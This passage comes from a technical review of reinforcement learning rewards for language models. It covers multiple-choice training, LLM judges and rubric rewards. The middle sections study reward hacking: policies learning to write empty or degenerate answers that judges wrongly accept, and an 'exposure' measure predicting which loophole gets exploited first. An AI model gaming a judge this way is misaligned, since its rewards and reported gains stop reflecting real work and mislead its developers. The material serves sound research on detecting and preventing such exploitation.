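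Other parts of the training setup can matter more than the distractors. AlphaMed started from the same Llama model and reached 76.2% on MedQA with ordinary distractors, while Guo and colleagues' run with rewritten ones reached 66.1%. AlphaMed also trained on MedMCQA questions. But Liu and colleagues' runs on only 1,200 questions gained up to 15.5 points on MedQA, while Guo and colleagues gained 3.1 points from the full set of original questions, with almost the same starting score. The reason for the difference is unclear.

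### Should trainers remove the options?

Some developers of larger models avoid multiple-choice questions. ByteDance converted them to fill-in-the-blank or short-answer form for *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), to rule out guessing and test reasoning better. According to aicatnews' *Kimi k1.5*, a second-hand summary, Moonshot excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions from the training data for its Kimi k1.5 model because they are easy to exploit. DeepSeek, however, kept multiple-choice questions when training R1.

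Converting multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones brings back the problem of matching free text. For *Seed1.5-Thinking*, ByteDance used a language model to decide whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. Some questions also stop making sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is not true?" Guo and colleagues compared keeping the options in MedQA with three ways of converting the questions. The table gives average accuracy on the same five medical benchmarks.

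| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple-choice questions | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions left out | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Questions rewritten by a language model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Options kept, distractors strengthened | 42.62% | 51.90% |

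Conversion made almost no difference for Qwen2 and raised Llama's average by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Strengthening the distractors worked better for both models, but the comparison is biased towards keeping the options, because four of the five benchmarks are multiple-choice. On the fifth, PubMedQA, which the researchers treated as a short-answer test, all three conversion methods beat stronger distractors for Llama, though not for Qwen2.

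A study of audio models suggests that multiple-choice tests can greatly overstate what a model has learned. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, trained two models on 10,446 questions about sounds, music and speech. They tested each model with and without the answer options, and also replaced the recordings with silence. In the tests without options, a language model compared the answers with the references. The table gives the gains from GRPO over the untrained model, under the same test conditions, on MMAU, a set of 1,000 audio questions.

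| Options in training | Test | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Options and real audio | +8.0 | +14.8 |
| Yes | Options and silence | +6.7 | +11.2 |
| Yes | Real audio, no options | +1.2 | +2.3 |
| No | Real audio, no options | +1.9 | +2.0 |

Most of the improvement required the answer options but not the recording. In one example, the trained model had to identify the nursery rhyme someone was whistling. It correctly chose "Mary Had a Little Lamb", but gave the same answer when the recording was silent. Without the options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

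Part of the 14.8-point gain came from following the format. Before training, Qwen2-Audio gave an answer that wasn't among the choices on 17.2% of questions. GRPO reduced this to 7.6%, which could explain up to 9.6 points of the gain.

For training without options, Chen and colleagues used a containment reward, because exact match would have rejected correct answers written as full sentences. The containment reward works like cover exact match but accepts only whole words, so "male" doesn't match "female". The average reward settled between 0.3 and 0.5, versus about 0.5 with options, so a shortage of rewarded answers probably doesn't explain the small gains.

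The reward may still have been a poor training signal, because it gives no credit for paraphrases that the judge would accept and can give credit to a response that lists several possible answers. Training also lasted only 200 steps. The result with silence applies only to models that need a recording, since the text of a medical exam question usually contains the necessary information. But most of the gain disappeared without options, which is a concern for text models too, because AlphaMed and most of Guo and colleagues' comparisons relied on multiple-choice tests.

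### How the format changes the way a model reasons

Answer options affect a model's style of reasoning as well as its score. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on mathematics problems in two forms, one asking for a free-form answer and the other listing five options, with distractors written by GPT-4o. Both used only an accuracy reward. A language model then classified the responses along six dimensions, such as whether the reasoning worked from details to a general conclusion or the reverse.

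Lee and colleagues found that the question format changed the reasoning much more than the subject did. Cohen's d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, reached 1.5 between multiple-choice and free-form training but stayed below 0.2 between mathematics and general knowledge.

The model trained on multiple-choice questions gave shorter, more structured responses and considered several approaches early on, while the free-form model usually followed one approach and checked it repeatedly. On a set of general requests, the free-form model used the word "wait" 8.76 times per response, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice model. Lee and colleagues don't recommend one style over the other. The difference fits the short reasoning in *Med-RLVR*, whose model never learned to check its own work.

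### Turning open-ended requests into choices

Open-ended requests can also be converted into multiple-choice questions. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 requests from existing datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They showed the policy both responses in random order and rewarded it for choosing the preferred one. A program could check the choice even though the original request had no single right answer.

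Multiple-choice questions train the policy to compare responses rather than write them. When the researchers used only these questions, the policy's own responses became very short. They therefore added some ordinary writing practice, scored by a reward model, with 5% as many prompts as the standard reward-model run and a weight of 0.1 in the training objective. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks covering conversation, creative writing and following instructions.

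| Model | Untrained | Reward model only | Choices plus reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The first two models, which had already learned to reason at length, averaged 3.29 and 2.30 points higher than when trained with the reward model alone. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had not learned to do this, averaged only 0.50 points higher and did worse on three of the seven benchmarks. The averages also combine benchmarks with very different scales. AlpacaEval 2.0, a conversation benchmark, accounts for nearly half of the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's 3.29-point gain.

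The extra preference data might explain the improvement, since the reward-model run never used the paired responses. To check this, Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained the same R1-Distill model directly on the pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more probable than rejected ones. It scored only 33.77, so the pairs alone were not enough. But this run also lacked the additional writing practice, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the multiple-choice format.

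Two-option questions have the highest rate of lucky guesses, and the rejected response is the only distractor. The researchers removed pairs on which the model already chose correctly more than 85% of the time, which excludes the weakest distractors, but the reward still depends on the original preferences. If the people or models that ranked the responses favoured length or a confident tone, a policy could earn the reward by learning to recognise those features.

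## How do models fool a judge that compares answers with a reference?

Rule-based checkers can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, such as "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours", so developers often use a judge instead. The judge reads the reference answer and the policy's response, usually along with the question, and decides whether the two answers match. The response gets a reward of 1 if they do and 0 otherwise.

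Judges are good at comparing ordinary responses with a reference. On VerifyBench, a human-labelled test of this task, OpenAI's GPT-4o is right 94.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a common rule-based checker. But some judges accept responses that contain no answer, even when they are given the reference.

### Responses without an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this weakness when a training run failed. They were using REINFORCE to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were the same stock phrase for introducing a solution, with no solution after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the responses.

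The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained no answer, only a blank space, a punctuation mark or a generic opening phrase. The table shows each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench and how often it accepted these responses across five benchmarks.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
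| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained as a judge) | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained as a judge) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses poorly predicts how easily it can be fooled. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted more than four times as many empty responses.

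A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters judged well and made few false acceptances, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare their own solution, instead of the policy's, with the reference. An experiment supports this explanation for mathematics. Removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's false acceptances on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, however, they fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question also has a drawback, because a judge often needs it to decide whether two free-text answers mean the same thing.

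Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Which judges are harder to fool?

Huang and colleagues tested judges on 13 kinds of degenerate answer, including meaningless text and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. Every judge that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict accepted some of them. The researchers also fine-tuned a judge, which a policy later exploited. After fine-tuning, this judge was easier to fool in some ways, and its acceptance of answers that open with a claim of authority rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

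xVerify, a family of judges trained to give a verdict without reasoning, accepted almost none. When Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment and performance didn't collapse. They recommend judges of this kind, partly because degenerate text can't steer reasoning that the judge never writes.

However, direct verdicts alone don't stop a judge from being fooled. The general-purpose judges in the table also answered only yes or no, and two of them accepted most of the empty responses. Multi-sub RM also gives direct verdicts, but its developers trained it for the task. The evidence therefore favours training a judge specifically to give direct verdicts.

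Training a judge on examples of empty answers also helps. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses and scored 94.5% on VerifyBench. They didn't use the judge to train a policy.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a later experiment that tested a retrained judge in GRPO. With the original judge, five of ten runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Retraining the judge on known degenerate answers prevented these collapses, but a new search found other degenerate answers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that a trained judge with 95.3% accuracy on regular responses accepted 15.1% of responses with no final answer. Adding programmed checks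 reduced that rate to 11.5%.

These tests measure which answers a judge will accept, but a policy may not learn to write those answers. Huang and colleagues made their exploited judge by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The original model accepted more than 20% of answers in several degenerate classes, yet when they used it as a judge in training, the policy didn't exploit it.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

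Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose an explanation. GRPO can reinforce a degenerate answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's exposure as the policy's rate of producing it multiplied by the judge's rate of wrongly accepting it. Multiplying by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded ones:

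$$\text{exposure per step}=N\times p\times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and $f$ is the judge's false-acceptance rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2.13% of responses and fools the judge 61% of the time has an exposure of about 3.3. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.59% of responses has an exposure of about 1.4. The first should therefore become common sooner, although the judge accepts it less often.

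*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* had already linked the damage from a faulty checker to how often the policy produced the pattern that triggered the fault, but it used deliberately introduced faults. Lyu and colleagues tested existing flaws in real judges and recorded the flaws' exposure scores before training.

Only 19 of the 174,760 responses sampled from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, belonged to any of the study's 14 classes of degenerate answers, so the researchers introduced these patterns through supervised fine-tuning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced some with degenerate ones, with each class making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. Across three random seeds, each class appeared once at each percentage. The fine-tuning changed how often the policy produced a pattern but not how often a judge accepted it.

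They trained these policies with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using seven judges. The judge's verdict was the only reward. The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each:

- 24 runs combined four judges, three seeds and two sets of problems. The untrained policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times.
- Nine runs used three other judges on the hard problems, to test whether the findings carried over.
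- Three control runs used the most vulnerable judge and the hard problems, but no planted patterns.

Every 10 steps, the policy gave 200 answers to separate test problems. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted answers with that pattern rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's production rate and its false-acceptance rate. That pattern had the highest false-acceptance rate in only six runs and the highest production rate in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither rate. With the three additional judges, exploitation occurred in five runs, and the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all five.

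False-acceptance rates still helped predict whether a pattern would be exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-acceptance rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time, counting ties as half. It had higher exposure 97.4% of the time. Exposure's main advantage was in predicting which pattern would be exploited first.

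The results also help explain what Huang and colleagues found. Their fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original model on ordinary answers, but it accepted two of the planted patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three hard-problem runs and the original in only one.

### Tests with fewer planted patterns

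In the main runs, degenerate answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary training data would contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

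| Judge | More common pattern: production rate × acceptance rate | More often accepted pattern: production rate × acceptance rate | Exposures per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 2.13% × 61% | 0.59% × 90% | 3.33 and 1.35 | More common |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.46% × 69% | 0.66% × 86% | 4.33 and 1.46 | More common |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 1.87% × 30% | 1.40% × 90% | 1.43 and 3.23 | More often accepted |

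In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. This is good evidence that both rates matter, because predictions from either rate alone would have been wrong for some pairs.

Exposure also gave a rough estimate of when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the relationship was approximately

$$t\approx\frac{281}{x^{1.03}},$$

where $t$ is the training step and $x$ is the exposure per step. Doubling the exposure thus roughly halves the time to exploitation. An exposure of 2 gives about step 138, and an exposure of 4 gives about step 67. The six additional runs were faster, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, though still within the recorded margins of error.

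When one pattern is blocked, the model can exploit another. In four further runs, the researchers repeated an earlier experiment with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure predicted the first pattern exploited in three of the runs, while the false-acceptance rate predicted it in none. In the two runs that blocked the pattern exploited in the earlier experiment, another took its place only 10 and 20 steps later.

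Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens after the first pattern becomes common. In some runs, a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the first. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then spread only if its acceptance rate is higher and the policy still produces it.

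### Why did exploitation occur only on hard problems?

Policies with planted patterns exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. Some patterns on the easy problems didn't spread despite exposures as high as 9.4, well above those of many exploited patterns.

One possible explanation is that GRPO's advantage formula gives a rare success more weight than a common one. If the policy fails a hard problem seven times and writes one empty answer that the judge accepts, that answer is the only rewarded response in its group of eight and gets an advantage of 2.65. On an easy problem where five correct answers also earn the reward, the same empty answer would get only 0.58.

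The judges that policies could fool accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems early in training and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. If a judge accepts each response with 20% probability, an accepted empty answer is the only rewarded response in its group about 21% of the time. If the probability is 64%, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

The judge also sometimes rejects the degenerate answer, which then gets a negative advantage. On average, a pattern gains only if its acceptance rate $f$ is higher than the group's acceptance rate $q$. Its expected advantage is approximately

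$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this is about 0.98 when $q$ is 21% and −0.06 when $q$ is 64%. The pattern therefore spreads on hard problems but gains nothing on easy ones, where honest attempts earn the reward at least as often. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, but that wouldn't change the sign in either case.

The evidence that difficulty itself leads models to exploit the judge is strong but not conclusive. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it occur only on the easy ones. But the hard and easy sets also drew on different sources, and the researchers didn't train on hard and easy problems from a single source.

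### How often would this happen without planted patterns?

The experiments show what determines the order in which patterns are exploited, but they don't measure how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. None of the three control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps. In a separate check with the judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, an unmodified policy produced five degenerate responses out of 76,800. Even if a judge had accepted every degenerate answer, the unmodified policy's total exposure would have been below 0.03 per step, compared with at least 1.92 for every pattern exploited in the main runs.

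Longer or larger runs could still expose the same weaknesses. Huang and colleagues' policy, a 7-billion-parameter model with no planted patterns, began exploiting its judge after about 450 steps. At 8,192 responses per step, it had produced about 3.7 million responses by then, 48 times as many as Lyu and colleagues' policy produced in a 300-step run. Even a very rare pattern can earn some rewards in that many attempts. The two studies also used different policies and training problems, so the number of responses may not be the whole explanation.

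The study is also limited to one policy of 1.5 billion parameters and one type of problem, and it looked only for known classes of degenerate answer. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from just three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent.

### What an audit before training would measure

An audit based on exposure needs three measurements:

1. **How often the judge accepts each degenerate answer.** The judge should see the answers with the same prompt and settings as in training.
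2. **How often the starting policy produces each pattern.** Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 responses for each policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run. If a pattern never appears in a sample of this size, its exposure is probably no higher than 0.19 per step.
3. **How often the judge accepts the policy's ordinary responses.** A pattern with a lower acceptance rate than these responses is unlikely to spread at first.

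How often a judge accepts an empty answer depends on the exact wording of the answer and the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted one generic opening phrase on 24% of MATH problems in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but on 86% of problems in the audit by Lyu and colleagues, which used a different prompt and different problems. Among newer judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one kind of empty answer on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted the other kinds, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no kind on more than 1.5% of problems.

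If the audit finds a pattern with high exposure, developers can change the judge or block the pattern. They should then repeat the measurements, because another pattern may become the easiest to exploit. The threshold of 1.92 correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with additional judges, but it applies to this training setup and isn't a general safety limit.

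Developers also need to check responses during training, since an audit covers only known patterns and the policy keeps changing. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers can't tell from the usual training record whether a judge is accepting wrong answers. The record contains the prompts, responses and verdicts, and it would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong. The proof assumes that the judge is the only source of information about correctness. A person who reads the responses can often see that one contains no answer, and Moya and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the accepted responses to get this kind of independent information.

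## How does a judge turn a rubric into a reward, and does it help?

When a task has a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether a response matches it. That doesn't work for a request such as "My father has chest pain, what should I do?", which has many good responses. A rubric breaks the judgement into narrower questions, such as whether the response advises calling an ambulance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such rubrics as the reward in GRPO, and several later studies build on its method. An accuracy reward is a rubric whose only criterion is that the final answer matches the reference.

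### Writing the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had OpenAI models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They gave the model each question with a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's guidance. They asked for 7 to 20 criteria per rubric and got an average of 7.5.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table lists one criterion from each of the four categories.

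| Category | What it covers | Example criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts and safety checks | Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours |
| Important | Key reasoning and completeness | Explains that a partial correction comes first, to avoid complications |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra detail | Mentions what the patient's base deficit indicates |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes | Does not mention the risks of correcting too fast |

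Each criterion has to make sense on its own, so that a judge can check it without medical knowledge. The judge then depends on whoever wrote the criterion to get it right. If the reference answer gave the wrong dose, a rubric based on it would reward the wrong dose too.

Pitfalls with the same weight of −1 can be worded in opposite ways. The one in the table describes a fault, so a response that fits it is worse. But a pitfall in one of the science rubrics says that the answer must not make a certain assumption, so a response that fits it is better. When Gunjal and colleagues add up the verdicts themselves, they word pitfalls as things to avoid and give them a positive weight. Anyone who reuses the data has to check whether fitting each pitfall makes a response better or worse, or the reward may favour responses that make the mistake.

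### Two ways to combine the verdicts

In the first method, explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion $j$ as satisfied ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$), and the software takes a weighted average:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights $w_j$ by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The weights in a rubric with one criterion of each kind add up to 2.9.

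| Response | Weight earned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies all four criteria | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| Misses only the optional one | 2.6 | 0.90 |
| Misses only the important one | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Makes only the pitfall mistake | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Misses only the essential one | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| Misses the important and optional ones | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| Misses the important one and makes the pitfall mistake | 1.3 | 0.45 |

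Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but here the formula takes away only about a third of the reward. A response without the essential fact scores as well as one that states it but misses the important and optional criteria. Each essential criterion counts for even less in a longer rubric. With the average number and mix of criteria in the medical data, missing one essential criterion would lower the reward by about 0.18.

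With a weighted average, a response can make up for a critical omission with several lesser merits. A developer could prevent this by setting the reward to zero whenever a response fails an essential criterion. But if every rollout in a group failed it, which is most likely on hard questions, the model would learn nothing from that group under GRPO.

In the second method, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can treat a missing essential fact as disqualifying, although the prompt doesn't tell it to. With 16 rollouts and an average rubric, the judge gives only 16 scores per question instead of about 120 separate verdicts. But developers can't see which criterion lowered a score.

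### What the weights do inside a group

GRPO only compares responses to the same question. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference in reward between two such responses, $a$ and $b$, as

$$r_a-r_b=\sum_j \frac{w_j}{W}\,(c_{j,a}-c_{j,b}),\qquad W=\sum_j w_j .$$

A criterion that two responses both satisfy, or both miss, doesn't affect the difference between their rewards. If all eight rollouts in a group state the essential fact, the criterion for that fact has no influence on the update, however large its weight.

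If the rollouts in a group differ on only one criterion, its weight doesn't affect the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The only rollout to satisfy an optional criterion gets the same advantage as the only one to satisfy an essential criterion. The weights matter only when the rollouts differ on several criteria. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, would preserve the difference between optional and essential criteria.

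Separate verdicts can also make the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, Bhattarai and colleagues show that the error in the total has variance

$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{W^2}.$$

For the four weights above, this is $\tau^2/3.5$. But a judge that favours confident writing may score several criteria too high at once, and errors of that kind don't average out.

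### Rubrics against a single score

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 rollouts per prompt and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubric rewards with two simpler rewards. One was a plain score, in which the judge rated the response's overall quality from 1 to 10. The other was a reference-guided score, in which the judge rated how well the response compared with a reference answer.

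The clearest comparison used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The researchers trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others. When the judge used a rubric, it gave one overall score. The table shows the final HealthBench scores.

| | No rubric | Rubric written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
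| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the bottom right cell, the model that wrote the rubric saw the reference answer, but the judge saw only the rubric. A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points over the plain score's result. Where a reference answer already existed, turning it into a rubric added 4.2 points. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than the reference-guided score, but the 0.3-point gap between them doesn't support that.

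Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, about the same as synthetic rubrics written with a reference. The 1.1-point gap is too small to interpret, because what appears to be the same synthetic setup scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons.

That other comparison removed parts of the rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the additional criteria may help a little. Removing the category labels instead raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models write weak pitfalls because good ones require anticipating the policy's mistakes. Inconsistent wording could also make the pitfalls less effective.

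Which model writes the rubrics seems to matter less than whether it has access to a reference. Without one, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics written by a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the HealthBench responses. A policy that learned this judge's preferences would therefore do well on the test even if its medical advice hadn't improved. GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, is a better check because its questions have fixed answers. There, training on science rubrics beat the plain score by 7% in relative terms. Papernotes' *Rubrics as Rewards*, a second-hand summary of the 2026 conference version, gives the accuracies for each reward:

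| Reward | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 31.7% |
| Plain score | 34.8% |
| Reference-guided score | 36.5% |
| Generic rubric | 31.7% |
| Question-specific rubric, weighted average | 36.9% |
| Question-specific rubric, one overall score | 37.6% |

The best rubric method was only about 1 point ahead of the reference-guided score. Gunjal and colleagues tested each model ten times with the answer options in different orders, so their margins of error include variation between tests of the same model, but not between training runs.

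The generic rubric applied the same four criteria to every question, asking whether the response was correct, complete, concise and helpful. It did no better than the untrained model on GPQA-Diamond. On HealthBench, the summary gives it 12.5%, compared with 25.5% for the plain score. (These HealthBench figures are approximate, since they imply a 22% advantage for the best rubric method over the plain score, while the paper's abstract gives up to 31%.)

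Gunjal and colleagues conclude that generic criteria overlook what each question requires. That can't fully explain the result, because the plain score also has no question-specific criteria and did better. The generic rubric has four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, which allow only five different rewards, so many rollouts may have tied.

Rubrics can also come from the request instead of a reference answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 instructions and used code to verify some of the items. They ranked responses by checklist score and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting preferences, rather than with GRPO. The model's scores rose by a relative 5.4% to 6.9% on three conversation and instruction-following benchmarks, while other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed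 results.

### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

In May 2026, Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory applied rubrics to a larger collection of questions. A language model turned scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 70% of the questions, with 32 rollouts per question. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, saw the source passage, but the model being trained didn't. The judge could give partial credit on each criterion.

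| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score on new questions | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 84.53% | 85.44% |
| MATH | 50.06% | 52.88% |
| GPQA Main | 25.22% | 33.93% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.24% | 32.32% |

Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the same documents raised the rubric score to only 41.8%. GRPO's large gain may partly reflect what this particular judge tends to score highly, because the same judge supplied the training rewards and graded the test. The other four tests have fixed answers, so their results are stronger evidence that the model improved at more than scoring well with that judge.

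The GPQA gains are the largest of the four, which Bhattarai and colleagues attribute to its similarity to their science questions. But the untrained model scored no better than random guessing among GPQA's four options. If it often failed to give a readable answer, some of the gain may come from learning to state one clearly. The GSM8K gain is about 12 problems out of 1,319, which could be due to chance.

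The study reports only one training run, which used the rubric reward, and none with a plain score. It therefore shows that training with this reward worked, but not that dividing the reward into criteria was the reason.

### Is partial credit enough?

A weighted average already gives partial credit, which helps GRPO distinguish between imperfect responses. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (June 2026) argue that the reward should separate responses within a group more strongly. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained Qwen3-14B on the heart-related questions from Gunjal and colleagues' medical data. They used six rollouts per question and had GPT-OSS-120B check each criterion separately.

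Their "complexity" reward is

$$r=20\,\hat s^{\,1.2}\left(1+0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right),\qquad \hat s=\max(0,\,s-0.5\rho),$$

where $s$ is the share of positive points earned, $\rho$ is the share of negative points incurred and $n$ is the number of criteria. The "hybrid" reward gives up to 15 points for partial success and 5 more for a response that earns every positive point and incurs no negative ones. The table gives accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions.

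| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 36.2% |
| Weighted average | 39.6% |
| One overall score | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 49.8% |
| Complexity | 50.2% |

The new rewards performed far better than both older methods, and the gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions alone. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the bonus for long rubrics, which they expect to produce larger updates on difficult questions.

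GRPO's advantage formula contradicts this explanation. All six rollouts for a question are scored with the same rubric, so the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor, along with the factor of 20. The exponent of 1.2 remains but has little effect. For six rollouts with scores evenly spaced from 0.4 to 0.9, it raises the highest advantage from 1.46 to 1.49.

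A more plausible cause is that the new rewards use each criterion's own point value instead of four fixed weights, and subtract points for mistakes. If some pitfall criteria in the weighted-average run still described mistakes, their positive weight of 0.9 would have rewarded those mistakes. This explanation is untested, and the new rewards may also have had sign errors. An illustrative training example in the paper assigns −2 points to "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions", which would penalise a safe response. Variation between training runs could also contribute, because the researchers used a single random seed.

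Here too, the same model judged both the training and test responses. One co-author, a clinician, also reviewed 56 responses from the model trained with the complexity reward. The clinician found 34 acceptable and rated one unsafe, but judged that eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical advice. The clinician didn't review the untrained model's responses, so these ratings don't show whether training helped.

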